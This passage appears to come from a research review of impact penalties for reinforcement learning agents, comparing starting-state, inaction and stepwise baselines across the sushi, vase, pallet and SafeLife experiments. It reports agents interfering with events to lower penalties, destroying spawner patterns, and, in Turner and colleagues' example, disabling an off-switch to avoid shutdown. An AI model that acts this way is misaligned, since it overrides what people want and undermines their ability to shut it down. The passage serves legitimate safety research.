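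Krakovna replied that the baseline indicates what happens by default, not what should happen. It is meant to filter out effects that the agent did not cause. Specifying what should happen usually requires human input about the particular environment, which impact measures try to avoid. Shimi answered that killing someone by not acting still feels different from not killing someone by not acting. Krakovna compared doing nothing to never being deployed. If someone dies while the agent doesn't exist, she argued, the death is not part of the agent's impact. She thought the intuition came partly from the word "killing", which implies responsibility, and asked whether the question would remain if Shimi spoke of someone dying while the agent does nothing.

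This reply explains convincingly what the baseline is for. Shimi's suggestion blurs a distinction that Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) draw in *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance*. Research on side effects, they note, uses its baseline as a reference point for measuring impact, not as a standard for evaluating performance. They also start from a world in which nobody deploys the agent, but they measure how good that world is by the designer's own preferences. They call the result the baseline value, and an agent whose performance falls below it is detrimental. A low impact penalty therefore doesn't mean that the agent behaved well. A robot that stands idle while a house burns down has no impact and performs exactly at the baseline value, while a robot that puts out the fire has a large impact and performs far better.

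An agent with no interference incentive can also still rescue someone. The definition requires that no policy score higher than the baseline policy, but another policy may score the same. With the truncated version of relative reachability, a rescue may incur little or no penalty, because saving a person mostly opens up options. The absolute version also penalizes gains in options, so the task reward would have to outweigh that penalty.

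The reply works less well for the car, because the agent set it in motion. Doing nothing could mean that the agent stops controlling the car now, in which case the collision happens, or that the agent was never deployed, in which case the pedestrian would have lived. Krakovna's comparison with an agent that was never deployed supports only the second meaning.

A default can also be reversed without changing what is at stake. *OMIT the Action* (Lee, Song and colleagues, 2026) describes a badly injured deer and a friend who could end its suffering. In one version the friend waits for instructions, and in the other the friend will kill the deer unless someone intervenes. Not intervening leaves the deer alive in the first version and dead in the second. Lee and colleagues tested eight language models on 218 such pairs and counted how often a model chose not to intervene in both versions. The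 rate ranged from 6% for Gemini 2.0 Flash to 55% for Gemma 3 12B. They treat this as a bias, because the model's preferred outcome depends on the framing. An agent with no task and an inaction-based penalty would have no reason to intervene in either version. A side-effect penalty is meant to produce this behavior, but the same behavior would be a poor way to give moral advice.

### When preventing the event was the agent's job

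Doing nothing is hardest to defend when other people are relying on the agent to act. *A Causal Analysis of Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022) mentions someone who promises to water a neighbor's plants and doesn't. Under its definition, an event causes harm if it makes the outcome worse than a default level of well-being, and failing to act can count as such an event. The default depends on the context, and people may disagree about it.

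In Krakovna and colleagues' framework, if watering the plants is the agent's task, the designer rewards the agent for watering them, and dead plants are a failure at the task, not a side effect. The test removes that reward only to examine the penalty by itself.

This answer isn't enough when the agent has replaced someone and its task reward doesn't cover everything that person did. Beckers and colleagues describe a hospital system that reads brain scans and misses an operable tumor, and the patient dies. If the baseline policy is to install the system but have it make no recommendation, the patient dies in the baseline too, so the system counts as having no impact on the patient. But if the hospital had never installed the system, a human would have read the scan, and the patient would probably have lived. With that as the baseline, the death is an effect of deploying the system.

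Yang and colleagues' gridworlds contain a similar case. A bystander began trapped in a corner behind a box, and an assistant that could move any box left it there because freeing the bystander never helped the user. The assistant took nothing away from the bystander that an inactive assistant would have left. Yang and colleagues still count the outcome as a loss, because the bystander had more control when the assistant acted at random. Marklund and colleagues consider random action an unsuitable substitute for the absence of an agent, since random actions could change a great deal in some environments.

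Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, argue that no single default action suits every situation, so the user must state a default before asking whether an action did harm. The definition of an interference incentive likewise requires a baseline policy, which Krakovna and colleagues take as given, leaving the choice of baseline to later work. Their definition would apply equally well if the baseline policy were to answer every alarm in a hospital ward, and an agent that ignored an alarm to reduce its penalty would then be interfering.

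## Experiments with conveyor belts and larger simulated worlds

Krakovna and colleagues defined interference incentives in 2020, but they had already used the same test in their first sushi experiment in June 2018. They gave the agent no task, so that only the penalty could influence it, and checked whether it took the sushi dish off the conveyor belt. They ran further versions in 2019 and 2020, and other researchers tried larger simulated worlds in which patterns grow and die by themselves.

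### Sushi without an errand

In the 2018 gridworld, the belt moves one square after each of the agent's actions, and the agent can push the dish off the belt by stepping down into the dish's square. Every episode lasts 20 steps, and moving doesn't reduce the agent's reward. Krakovna and colleagues gave an episode a safety score of 50 if the person ate the sushi and 0 if not.

The experiment tested five penalties, with results averaged over five runs. Two used relative reachability, one with the starting-state baseline and one with the initial inaction baseline. Another two used the same baselines with a simple distance between variables such as positions. The fifth, called the reset penalty, depended on how hard it was to get back to the starting state. The agent removed the sushi under all three penalties that referred to the starting state. It let the person eat under both penalties with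 the inaction baseline, since the person also eats in that baseline. The value of β made no difference, because there was no task reward to weigh against the penalty.

The researchers also ran the gridworld with a vase on the belt and a reward of 50 for rescuing it. All three starting-state penalties did well in this version, so a designer who had run only this version would have had no reason to reject them.

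The agent with relative reachability and the inaction baseline was one of the successful ones, but it still occasionally took two steps down at the start of an episode and pushed the sushi off the belt by accident. It then had no reason to put the sushi back, because it could still reach the baseline state from there. Krakovna and colleagues expected that discounting, or a goal unrelated to the belt, would prevent this.

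### A goal beyond the belt

The 2019 revision of the paper added a goal by rewarding the agent for reaching a particular square. Krakovna and colleagues tested every combination of the three baselines and three deviation measures, with 20 random seeds and values of β from 0.1 to 300. On their scale, 0 means the agent interfered and 1 is the best possible result.

Relative reachability and attainable utility both scored 0 with the starting-state baseline and close to 1 with either inaction baseline. The first measure is built from states and the second from goals, so their matching results suggest that the baseline caused the difference in scores.

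An agent with no penalty scored only 0.8, but it had nothing to gain from either taking the sushi or leaving it. Pushing the dish off the belt didn't lengthen the route to the goal, so an agent that had not finished learning, or that broke ties arbitrarily, would sometimes push it off. The 0.8 is therefore weak evidence about incentives. The zeros are much stronger evidence, because those agents did worse than one with no reason to care about the sushi.

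Turner and colleagues ran a separate comparison in 2019, using a pallet instead of sushi. The agent has to reach a goal while a pallet moves toward a person, and it can block the pallet. The researchers compared seven agents, including one without a penalty, one with relative reachability and several versions of attainable utility. Most planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the world. Only the attainable utility agent with the starting-state baseline stopped the pallet.

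That version used the same 30 randomly generated goals and the same penalty weight as the other planning agents with attainable utility. One of those agents, which differed from it only in using the initial inaction baseline, let the pallet through. For a gridworld experiment, this is strong evidence that the baseline causes the interference.

### Why the return-to-start penalty failed once and then passed

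The reset penalty of 2018 and the 2019 combination of unreachability with the starting-state baseline measure almost the same thing, which is how hard it is to return to the start. Yet the first made the agent take the sushi and the second did not. The 2020 experiments included a reward for reversibility, which is the same idea again, and it didn't cause interference either. The rules of the gridworld had changed in the meantime:

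| Version | Task | Extra steps needed to take the sushi | Result when the agent is paid or penalized for its ability to return to the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2018 | None | Not applicable | Takes the sushi |
| 2019 | Reach a goal | None | Leaves it |
| 2020 | Reach a goal | Some | Leaves it |

In the later versions, the agent can't return to the starting state whatever it does, so the penalty is constant and the agent has no reason to save the sushi.

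The 2018 version had no goal and a fixed length of 20 steps. If the starting state was out of reach there too, every sequence of actions would have received the same total penalty, and the agent's behavior would have depended on chance in training. That could explain why the result changed once there was a goal. But an agent choosing at random would take the sushi only some of the time, while Krakovna and colleagues list the reset penalty as reaching the unsafe level. The 2018 penalty may instead have varied with the agent's actions. The published rules aren't detailed enough to determine which explanation is right.

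Either way, the 2019 pass is no evidence that a return-to-start penalty is safe in a restaurant where the agent can put everything back. The same penalty also failed to prevent damage in a second gridworld, where the agent has to push a box out of its way without trapping it in a corner. Moving the box in any direction incurs the maximum penalty, so the agent takes the shorter path and leaves the box stuck in the corner.

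### Future tasks, exact and learned

The 2020 version is a harder test of the incentive, because an agent that takes the sushi has to follow a longer route to its goal. Krakovna and colleagues used it to test their reward for being able to complete future tasks. They ran the test with and without the baseline policy they had added to remove the incentive.

Each agent trained for 50,000 episodes in the sushi world, with its random exploration gradually falling to zero. The interference counts cover the last 1,000 episodes. When the future-task reward was computed exactly, agents interfered once per episode without a baseline and never with one. The agent with no auxiliary reward never interfered, as expected, because the sushi was no longer in its way.

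Exact computation becomes impractical as the number of states grows, so the researchers also trained a small neural network to estimate how well the agent could reach a given goal from a given state. Agents using these estimates interfered 0.64 ± 0.07 times per episode without a baseline and 0.05 ± 0.01 times with one, averaged over 50 seeds. Errors in the estimates weakened the interference incentive, so agents without a baseline sometimes left the sushi alone. The errors also made the baseline correction less reliable, so agents with a baseline still took the sushi in about one episode in 20.

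The same agents also had to avoid side effects in four worlds where nothing moves unless the agent moves it. The table gives the average number of interference behaviors or side effects per episode:

| Auxiliary reward | Sushi | Vase in the way | Box in the way | Two boxes, two coins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Reversibility | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Future tasks, exact, no baseline | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
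| Future tasks, exact, with baseline | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Future tasks, learned, no baseline | 0.64 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| Future tasks, learned, with baseline | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.22 | 0.53 |

The baseline makes no difference in the last three columns. Testing only in these static worlds would not have revealed a difference between the two future-task rewards, even though one of them makes the agent take somebody's food.

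The first two rows also show that passing the sushi test alone means little. An agent with no safeguard passes it, and so does one with a reversibility reward that is always zero in this world. A penalty has to pass the sushi test and also prevent damage elsewhere, and only the exact future-task reward with a baseline scored perfectly on both.

### What small tabular agents can show

Most of the sushi agents were tabular, meaning they stored a separate estimate of future reward for each action in each state. In a small world, such an agent can try everything many times and find the best policy. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues calculated the best policy directly from the rules and confirmed that each tabular agent had converged to it.

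The experiments therefore come close to calculating which behavior scores highest under a given penalty. If that behavior is interference, the penalty is at fault, because the agent has learned correctly.

These experiments cannot show how often the problem would arise in practice. The researchers built the sushi world around one event worth preventing, put the agent next to it and made prevention easy. The diner follows a fixed rule and never objects, takes the dish back or switches the robot off. One interference per episode confirms that the incentive exists in that world, but it doesn't measure how likely a robot in a real restaurant is to act on it.

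The methods also depend on the worlds being small. In 2018, Krakovna and colleagues assumed that the agent knew every state, could compute reachability between every pair of states and could simulate what would happen if it did nothing. They acknowledged that these assumptions were generally unrealistic. In 2020, the exact future-task method ran out of memory in a puzzle with three boxes and three coins.

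### A world of living cells

SafeLife, Wainwright and Eckersley's larger simulated world, has billions of possible states. It is based on the Game of Life, in which each square of a grid is alive or dead. A dead cell with exactly three living neighbors comes to life, and a living cell dies if it has fewer than two living neighbors or more than three. An agent moves through the grid, adding or removing cells. It must either remove red cells or create patterns on marked squares, then leave through an exit. Green patterns don't affect its reward, but they are fragile. Some levels contain spawners, which keep producing yellow cells at random.

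To score side effects in a level that changes by itself, Wainwright and Eckersley need to know what the level would have looked like without the agent. They calculate the score in three steps:

1. They run a copy of the level for as long as the episode lasted, with no action by the agent. They then run it for another 1,000 steps and record how often each square holds each type of cell.
2. They do the same from the state in which the agent left the real level.
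3. For each cell type, they calculate the least work needed to turn one set of averages into the other, known as the earth mover's distance. Moving a cell one square counts as about 0.2, moving it five squares as about 0.76, and adding or removing it as 1.

Spawners are random, so two runs differ even if the agent does nothing in both. With 1,000 states, this difference is roughly 10% of the average number of randomly generated cells. A normalized score of about 0.1 for yellow cells therefore means that the agent had no detectable effect on them.

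Wainwright and Eckersley reserved this score for testing. In training they used a simpler penalty with the starting-state baseline, partly because it doesn't require the agent to simulate the level. The agent lost λ points whenever a cell changed from its starting value and got them back if it restored the cell. The researchers didn't expect this penalty to work well in changing levels.

Such a penalty gives an agent a reason to destroy a spawner. The agent loses λ points for each new yellow cell on a square that began empty, and regains them by removing the cell. Destroying the spawner prevents all the later losses. Wainwright and Eckersley report that in an otherwise empty region, an agent trained this way would destroy the spawners rather than let them create new patterns.

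The results for levels where the agent had to remove red cells near spawners are striking. Each row averages 100 test levels, played 10 times each, and the side-effect scores are fractions of the largest possible effect:

| Penalty λ | Share of task completed | Steps taken | Side effects on green cells | Side effects on yellow cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.76 | 131 | 0.28 | 0.09 |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | 988 | 0.23 | 0.91 |
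| 1.0 | 0.29 | 998 | 0.10 | 0.87 |
| 1.5 | 0.01 | 1,001 | 0.01 | 0.11 |

Without a penalty, the agent had no detectable effect on the yellow patterns. With λ = 0.5, it destroyed most of them. It also took more than seven times as long, nearly reaching the episode time limit. The researchers trained the agents on one level after another, and in a level with spawners the penalty builds up soon after the start, so an agent has reason not to begin a new level. At λ = 1.5, the agent did almost none of its task and left the yellow cells alone.

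SafeLife's official safety score counts only the green cells. By that measure, the penalty with λ = 0.5 improves the score slightly, from 0.28 to 0.23. The interference is visible only because Wainwright and Eckersley reported the yellow cells separately.

The penalty's effect varied by task. When the agents had to create patterns near spawners, side effects on yellow cells stayed between 0.09 and 0.10 up to λ = 1.0 and reached only 0.27 at λ = 1.5. A plausible reason is that these agents, unlike those trained to remove red cells, hadn't already learned how to remove cells. A tabular agent in a small gridworld finds the behavior that the penalty favors most, but an agent in SafeLife may have an incentive to interfere and never learn to act on it, at least until it becomes more capable.

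### Attainable utility in SafeLife

*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) tested attainable utility in SafeLife with the stepwise inaction baseline. The agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a neural network learned to compress the agent's observations into a single number. That number served as the only auxiliary goal and was not deliberately connected to green cells or the task.

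For comparison, Turner and colleagues also trained agents with no penalty and agents with a penalty on distance from the starting state. In the three tasks without spawners, the starting-state penalty did well on side effects. In two of them it did better than attainable utility, although its agents earned less reward. Turner and colleagues explain that in a static level, distance from the starting state correlates strongly with the hidden safety score. In such levels, the starting-state penalty therefore trains agents on nearly the same measure used to score their side effects.

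The order reversed in the task with spawners. The agents with attainable utility earned 111% of the reward of the unpenalized agents and had 39% of their side effects. The agents with the starting-state penalty wandered erratically and usually earned no reward. When the world keeps changing, a starting-state penalty can apparently not only make an agent interfere but also swamp the task reward with penalties for events unrelated to the agent, so that the agent hardly learns its task.

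This is good evidence that attainable utility can reduce damage in a busy world, but it doesn't test interference. Turner and colleagues scored only the green cells, so an agent could have destroyed every yellow pattern without affecting its result. They also evaluated the agents on their training levels, usually eight per run. A direct test would train agents with each baseline and score the yellow cells separately. Wainwright and Eckersley did this only for the starting-state baseline.

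### Later experiments

In *Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)*, Miret, Majumdar and Wainwright (2020) trained two agents in SafeLife. They trained a safety agent only to minimize side effects, and a second agent to do the task, penalizing it when its choices differed too much from the safety agent's. They wanted to train the safety agent once, on a simple task, and reuse it in other tasks, including levels that change by themselves.

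The choice of baseline matters even more in such a design. The safety agent learns from a side-effect signal at each step. If that signal compares the level with its starting state, as Wainwright and Eckersley's training penalty did, the safety agent has a reason to suppress natural change and could pass this tendency on to every agent it guides.

More recent work still uses stepwise penalties in small worlds. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (Tong, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a gridworld based on the Chinese story of Sima Guang, who smashed a large water vat to save a child who had fallen in. The agent has to reach a goal, avoid breaking vats needlessly and rescue anyone trapped inside one. Its task reward is only for reaching the goal quickly, so the other two aims depend on auxiliary rewards. The side-effect penalty uses the stepwise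 inaction baseline and counts only losses.

In one layout with a trapped person, agents given only the task reward and this penalty left 99.7% of the vats intact but rescued the person in only 0.3% of episodes. The penalty worked as intended, but it gave the agents no reason to help. When Tong and colleagues added a reward for improving the other person's situation, the rescue rate rose to 99.8%.

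The experiment can't show whether the penalty causes interference, because nothing in the simulated world changes unless the agent acts. The trapped person doesn't move, and the vats stay whole unless the agent breaks them.

All of these experiments used reinforcement learning agents in grids. *Task Success Is Not Enough*, the office benchmark for language models, measures unauthorized changes rather than interference. To test a language-model agent for interference, researchers would need an office where events happen without the agent's involvement. For example, a colleague might have scheduled an email for noon while the agent works on an unrelated task under instructions to keep side effects to a minimum. If the agent canceled the email under those instructions but left it alone without them, it would be interfering in the same way as the agent that took the sushi.

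## Comparing with a world where the agent never acted

A designer can stop an agent from resisting natural change by letting the reference state change too. The initial inaction baseline does this by comparing the actual world with one in which the agent has done nothing since the start. The diner eats the sushi in both worlds, so the meal doesn't add to the difference between them. If the agent takes the dish, the two worlds differ, and as Krakovna told AXRP, any such difference is attributed to the agent.

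Armstrong and Levinstein (2015), in *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences*, proposed this kind of comparison for very powerful AI systems. They describe the world by millions or even billions of unrelated variables, such as the air pressure in Dhaka and the closing numbers of the Shanghai stock exchange. Let X be the event that someone turns the AI on, and let V be one possible set of values for all the variables. Their simplest penalty is

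R = the largest value, over all V, of |P(V given X) − P(V given not X)|

Suppose the only variable is whether the diner has eaten the sushi by noon. Without the AI, the probability that the diner has eaten it is 1. If the AI leaves the sushi alone, the probability is still 1 and R is 0. If the AI takes it, the probability falls to 0 and R is 1, the highest value possible.

### Why doing nothing scores best

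In a world without randomness, an agent that follows the baseline policy of doing nothing is always in the state that the baseline predicts. All three deviation measures are 0 when the actual and baseline states are the same, and none of them can be negative, so no policy can have a lower impact penalty than doing nothing.

The reward for future tasks needs a longer proof because it gives the agent credit for what it can still do. In 2020, Krakovna and colleagues changed this reward to depend on two states: s_T, the actual state after T steps, and s′_T, the state after T steps of the baseline policy. For each possible future task, they imagine the actual agent starting from s_T and a reference agent starting from s′_T, both taking the quickest route to the goal. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the actual agent receives its reward of 1 only when both are there. If the actual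 agent needs n steps and the reference agent needs n′, the reward comes after max(n, n′) steps and is discounted to γ^max(n, n′).

The proof then takes four steps:

1. max(n, n′) is never smaller than n′. Because γ is below 1, a longer wait makes the reward smaller, so γ^max(n, n′) ≤ γ^n′.
2. An agent that has followed the baseline policy is in s′_T itself. For that agent n = n′, so it earns exactly γ^n′.
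3. At every time step and for every future task, the baseline policy therefore earns at least as much as any other policy.
4. Weighting each task by its probability, discounting and adding everything up preserves the inequality, so W(π) ≤ W(π′) for every policy π.

This rules out an interference incentive under the formal definition. If the reference agent can never complete a task, n′ is infinite and the task is worth 0 whatever the actual agent does. Once the diner has eaten the sushi in the comparison world, the agent earns nothing for still being able to use it.

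In the earlier two-state world, with γ = 0.9 and both future tasks equally likely, staying put is now worth only 0.5β, so interfering changes from a gain of 0.405β to a loss of 0.045β.

In worlds without randomness, the new reward creates the same incentives as truncated relative reachability. For a single goal state, the relative reachability penalty is

max(γ^n′ − γ^n, 0) = γ^n′ − γ^max(n, n′)

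The agent can't influence γ^n′, which depends only on the baseline, so reducing the penalty and increasing the reward amount to the same thing.

### No reason to take the sushi, and sometimes no reason to leave it

The proof shows that interference can't earn more than doing nothing, but it may earn the same. In the plate model, suppose the agent has taken the plate off the belt and can put it back on any cell. In the comparison world, the diner has eaten by step 3, and from then on only one of the five states is reachable. The agent with the plate can reach all five, including the one where the diner has eaten. It has gained four reachable states and lost none, so the deviation is 0 under truncated relative reachability and 4/5 under the absolute version.

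The result depends on what the agent can do with the plate. The table gives the deviation at each step from step 3 onward, with γ = 1:

| Where the agent can put the plate back | Truncated | Absolute |
|---|---|---|
| Any cell | 0 | 4/5 |
| Cell 3 only | 0 | 2/5 |
| Nowhere | 1/5 | 2/5 |

With the truncated version, an agent can keep the sushi from the diner for all of lunch without a penalty, as long as it could still give it back. With γ = 0.9, keeping the plate would incur a small penalty, about 0.04 per step in the top row, because putting the plate back and waiting for the diner takes two steps.

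This is why the agents that pushed the dish off the belt by accident in the first sushi experiment then left it there.

Truncation does discourage interference that becomes permanent. The first version of the 2018 paper by Krakovna and colleagues repeats its small sushi calculation with the inaction baseline. As before, the goal is worth g and putting the sushi away costs m in effort. The agent's total reward is

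g − m − β(2 + 2γ − γ² − γ³) if it puts the sushi away

g − β if it waits

Waiting is better for every γ between 0 and 1. At γ = 1, the difference is m + β. Once the agent has put the sushi away and reached its goal, nobody can eat the sushi any more, and the truncated penalty counts that loss.

The difference between no incentive and a penalty matters most when the agent has a task. If the dish is on the robot's shortest route, pushing it aside saves time and is an ordinary side effect. If the robot could put the dish back, the absolute penalty would discourage the push, but the truncated penalty with γ = 1 would not discourage it at all, so the robot would push the dish to save even a little time.

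### Simulating a world that nobody observes

The agent can't observe the world where it never acted, so it has to infer what would have happened there. In *Low-impact agency*, Naiff and Goel (2023) call this counterfactual reasoning, because it concerns how the past would have gone differently. Predicting the effects of a future action is a different problem, and the agent can later check that prediction against what happens.

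In their 2020 experiments, Krakovna and colleagues replaced the perfect model of no-ops with the agent's own experience. The agent recorded the next state whenever it tried a no-op, and assumed that nothing would change in states where it hadn't yet tried one. The results were similar to those with an exact model. This is encouraging because the agent needs to predict the outcome of only one action. But an agent in a small gridworld returns to the same few states thousands of times, while a restaurant robot can't repeat a lunch service to see what would have happened without it.

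Errors in the simulation can bring back the interference incentive. Suppose the simulator leaves out the diner, so the plate stays at the end of the belt in the comparison world. The agent then gains 14.4β by taking the plate, the same as with the starting-state baseline. If the simulator includes the diner but predicts the meal two steps late, the gain is 1.6β. The simulation therefore has to be accurate about the events the agent could prevent, including what other people are about to do.

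### Never deployed, or deployed but idle

A delivery robot might stop in a narrow restaurant aisle and block a waiter. If the baseline is repeated no-ops, the robot also stands in the aisle in the comparison world, so the obstruction incurs no penalty. In a world without the robot, the waiter would walk through. Lindner and colleagues mention this difference in a footnote, noting that an agent's mere presence can influence its environment.

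Marklund and colleagues' model has separate rules for the world with an agent and the world without one. In one example, the state of the world is a square on a 48-by-48 grid, and people want it to be close to an ideal square. Without an agent, people move the state one square closer with probability 0.8 at each step until it reaches the ideal. After deployment, the agent's actions determine where the state goes, so an agent that always chooses "stay" freezes it. The world without an agent is worth about 7.8, of which 4.1 comes from the world's initial condition and 3.7 from the improvements people make later. This agent would preserve the 4.1 but prevent the improvements, so it would be detrimental by their definition.

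Armstrong and Levinstein use a world in which the AI never turns on as the baseline. To give that world a definite probability, they suggest sending the start signal along a wire that passes through something with a tiny chance of blocking it, such as an unstable gas. The AI then compares the world in which the signal arrived with the one in which it did not. But people would notice the failure and probably try again, so the comparison world would soon contain the AI as well. Armstrong and Levinstein mention possible ways to make the AI disregard such attempts, but leave the details to other work.

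They also have to deal with effects that the AI can't avoid. Its own electricity consumption can't be one of the variables, because it differs between the two worlds whatever the AI decides. The whole county's consumption might be acceptable, since the AI's share could be too small to detect. They also suggest keeping the AI in a sealed box so that people don't notice it is active, and any visible impact comes from its decisions rather than its existence. Even so, the news that the AI had done anything at all might spread and affect economic policy or later AI research. No penalty weight would then be safe, because the AI would have to choose between doing nothing and having a large impact.

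Experiments avoid most of this by using no-ops. Krakovna and colleagues assume that a no-op has the same effect as switching the agent off for one step. This is reasonable in a gridworld where nobody reacts to the agent, but it is a much stronger assumption in a workplace where people have reorganized their work around the agent.

### Damage that would have happened anyway

The baseline removes the interference incentive by ignoring outcomes that would have occurred by default, but it also ignores them when the agent causes them. If a vase is due to fall off a belt at step 10 and the agent smashes it at step 4 to save time, the actual and comparison worlds differ for six steps and then match again. The agent is penalized only for those six steps, however long the episode lasts.

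The worse the outcome of doing nothing, the more damage an agent can cause without penalty. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent driving a car on a winding road. If the agent does nothing, the car crashes, so the agent incurs no penalty for spilling coffee in the car. They make this point about the stepwise baseline, but the initial inaction baseline can have the same problem. Lindner and colleagues describe an agent that takes over from a human driver while the car is moving. If that agent did nothing from the start, the car would probably crash too.

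When the default outcome is a crash, relative reachability can miss far more than the spilled coffee. The truncated version counts only states that are reachable from the wreck but not from the actual state. Very few states are reachable from a wreck, so nearly any damage short of a crash adds little or nothing to the penalty. The absolute version also penalizes gained options, and an intact car gives the agent many options that a wreck does not, so the agent incurs a large penalty for staying on the road. Without a task reward, its best policy would be to let the car crash. The formal test would find no interference incentive, because the baseline policy also lets the car crash.

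The designer's description of the world also affects how much damage the default hides. In the plate model, suppose again that the agent can save c points of effort by knocking the plate to the floor at step 3. If the description doesn't distinguish a ruined plate from an eaten one, the penalty is zero, and the agent ruins the sushi for any saving. With the starting-state baseline, the penalty of 14.4β could have deterred it. If the designer adds "ruined" as a sixth state, the truncated penalty becomes 1/6 per step, or 3β in total. The inaction baseline therefore needs a more detailed description that records whether the diner got the meal as well as whether the plate is empty.

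Krakovna defends the baseline on the grounds that default outcomes are not the agent's doing. That is true of a crash the agent merely failed to prevent, but not of the coffee, which the agent spilled. The baseline compares outcomes, so it can't distinguish a vase that the belt broke from one that the agent broke.

A better default would reduce the problem. For the car, Krakovna and colleagues suggest following the road, but they note that this policy is hard to define without referring to the task. A default that can keep a car on a winding road is also a large part of a self-driving system. Lindner and colleagues suggest that experts could write a safe default policy, though this takes time and is not always feasible. They consider designing one an open problem for any task that requires continuous control.

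### Undoing the task

This baseline also causes the offsetting described earlier, in which the agent puts a rescued vase back on the belt. In a small model by Krakovna and colleagues, the agent loses Tβ(1 − γ) over the remaining T steps if it keeps the vase safe, and m in effort if it breaks the vase. If m is smaller, the agent collects its reward and then breaks the vase. A designer could instead reward the agent for every step the vase stays intact, but Lindner and colleagues object that this would give the agent a reason to avoid being shut down.

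### A reference that depends on the clock

Because the comparison world keeps changing, the same actual state can incur different penalties at different times. In the plate model, if the agent can put the plate back anywhere, a plate off the belt has an absolute deviation of 0 at step 2 and 4/5 at step 3. Standard reinforcement learning methods assume that the reward depends only on the current state and action, which is part of the Markov property. A designer can restore this property by adding the step number to the state, but in an episode of 20 steps the agent then has about 20 times as many states to learn about.

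Krakovna, posting as Vika, suggested two other repairs. One is to use a single random state from the simulated run of no-ops as the baseline. This is simple, but it can bring back some of the interference incentive. If the designer draws the state uniformly from steps 1 to 20 of the plate model, it has a one in ten chance of coming from before the meal. Under truncated relative reachability, leaving the plate alone then incurs an average penalty of 1.44β, while taking it incurs none. The other repair is to calculate one penalty at the start of the episode. The designer simulates both the baseline policy and the agent's own policy for the same random number of steps and compares the resulting states. This requires a model of every action the agent might take.

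The starting point is also harder to choose outside gridworlds, whose episodes have an obvious first step. A household robot that has run for five years would have to compare today's house with how it would be if the robot had done nothing since it arrived. Naiff and Goel warn that reversing old changes could do severe harm, because people may have made decisions that depend on those changes. If the robot built a ramp in its first year and a wheelchair user has since moved in, the penalty can still give the robot a reason to remove the ramp.

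## Comparing with doing nothing for a single step

The stepwise inaction baseline gives the household robot no reason to remove its old ramp. The penalty compares the house with how it would be if the robot had done nothing instead of its last action, and the ramp is there in both cases. Turner and colleagues, who introduced this baseline in 2019, treat each baseline as an assumption about how the world comes to suit people. The starting-state baseline assumes that the world suited them when the agent began. The initial inaction baseline assumes that natural processes would have made the world suit them if the agent had done nothing from the start. The stepwise baseline allows for people and processes that keep adjusting to what the agent does, as the wheelchair user did by moving in.

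### One comparison for each action

In the plate model, suppose the plate has reached cell 3 and the diner is about to eat. The baseline starts from this moment and has the agent do nothing, so the diner eats. If the agent actually does nothing, the diner also eats, and the deviation is 0. Any event already under way appears on both sides of the comparison.

As with the initial inaction baseline, an agent that always does nothing has a deviation of 0 at every step, so in a world without randomness there is no interference incentive under the formal test. This agrees with the sushi experiments, where agents with the single-step baseline scored close to 1.

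Turner and colleagues introduced the baseline to prevent offsetting. A robot that rescues a vase incurs a penalty for the rescue at most once, in the same step that it earns the reward. One step later, the vase is safe whether the robot acts or does nothing, so the robot would gain nothing by undoing the rescue.

Experiments support this. In the 2019 version of the vase gridworld by Krakovna and colleagues, an agent with the initial inaction baseline and discounted relative reachability put the rescued vase back on the belt, while every deviation measure did well with the stepwise baseline. Turner and colleagues compared two planning agents that differed only in their baseline, and only the one with the initial inaction baseline put the vase back. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98 in Krakovna and colleagues' gridworld, so this test doesn't show that the stepwise baseline prevents damage,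 only that it doesn't cause offsetting.

Comparing with doing nothing for a single step removes the agent's reason to interfere, but it doesn't give the agent a reason to leave the plate alone. Suppose the agent takes the plate off the belt at the first step and can put it back on any cell. If it had done nothing, the plate would be on cell 2. The agent can reach all five states either way, so the deviation is 0, even under the absolute version. At every later step, the plate is off the belt in the baseline too. The diner misses lunch two steps after the agent took the plate, and by then the penalty no longer covers that action.

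### A vase that breaks three steps later

The same gap can hide damage. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of an agent that drops a vase from a high-rise building. Once the vase is falling, it will break even if the agent does nothing, so the baseline also includes a broken vase.

Suppose a robot lets go of a vase at the top of a stairwell. The vase will hit the floor three steps later, and until then the robot could still catch it. Let L be the deviation between a world with a broken vase and the same world with a whole one, using truncated relative reachability with no discount. Without rollouts, the penalty develops as follows:

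- When the robot lets go, the vase is in the air instead of in its hand. The robot can still catch it, so no state has become unreachable and the deviation is 0.
- While the vase falls, it is equally far down in the actual state and in the baseline, so the deviation is 0.
- When the vase hits the floor, it breaks in both, so the deviation is 0.

The robot has destroyed a vase without incurring a penalty, but only because it could have caught the vase after letting go. If a catch were impossible, every state with the vase in its hand would become unreachable as soon as the robot let go, and relative reachability would count the loss immediately. Reachability and attainable utility both measure what the agent could do if it acted as well as possible from now on. The single-step comparison therefore gives no penalty for damage that the agent could still prevent but doesn't.

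Turner and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with an off-switch example. An agent will be shut down for good unless it disables the switch within two steps, and its one auxiliary goal is worth a point for every step it stays on. The difference between staying on forever and being off is 1/(1 − γ), or 250 points at the γ of 0.996 used in their experiments. The single-step comparison penalizes disabling the switch by only 1 point, because an agent that does nothing now could still disable it at the next step. In the experiments, an agent with the single-step comparison disabled the switch at the default penalty weight, while one that looked further ahead did not.

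### Inaction rollouts

To look further ahead, the agent simulates a series of no-ops from the actual state and another from the baseline, and compares the two. Write Iᵏ(s) for the state that follows after k no-ops from s. For each goal or state x, let Vₓ(s) be its attainable utility or reachability from s. Krakovna and colleagues replace Vₓ(s) with a weighted average over the whole rollout:

RVₓ(s) = (1 − γ) Σₖ γᵏ Vₓ(Iᵏ(s)), for k = 0, 1, 2, …

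The deviation is then

d(s; s′) = Σₓ wₓ f(RVₓ(s′) − RVₓ(s))

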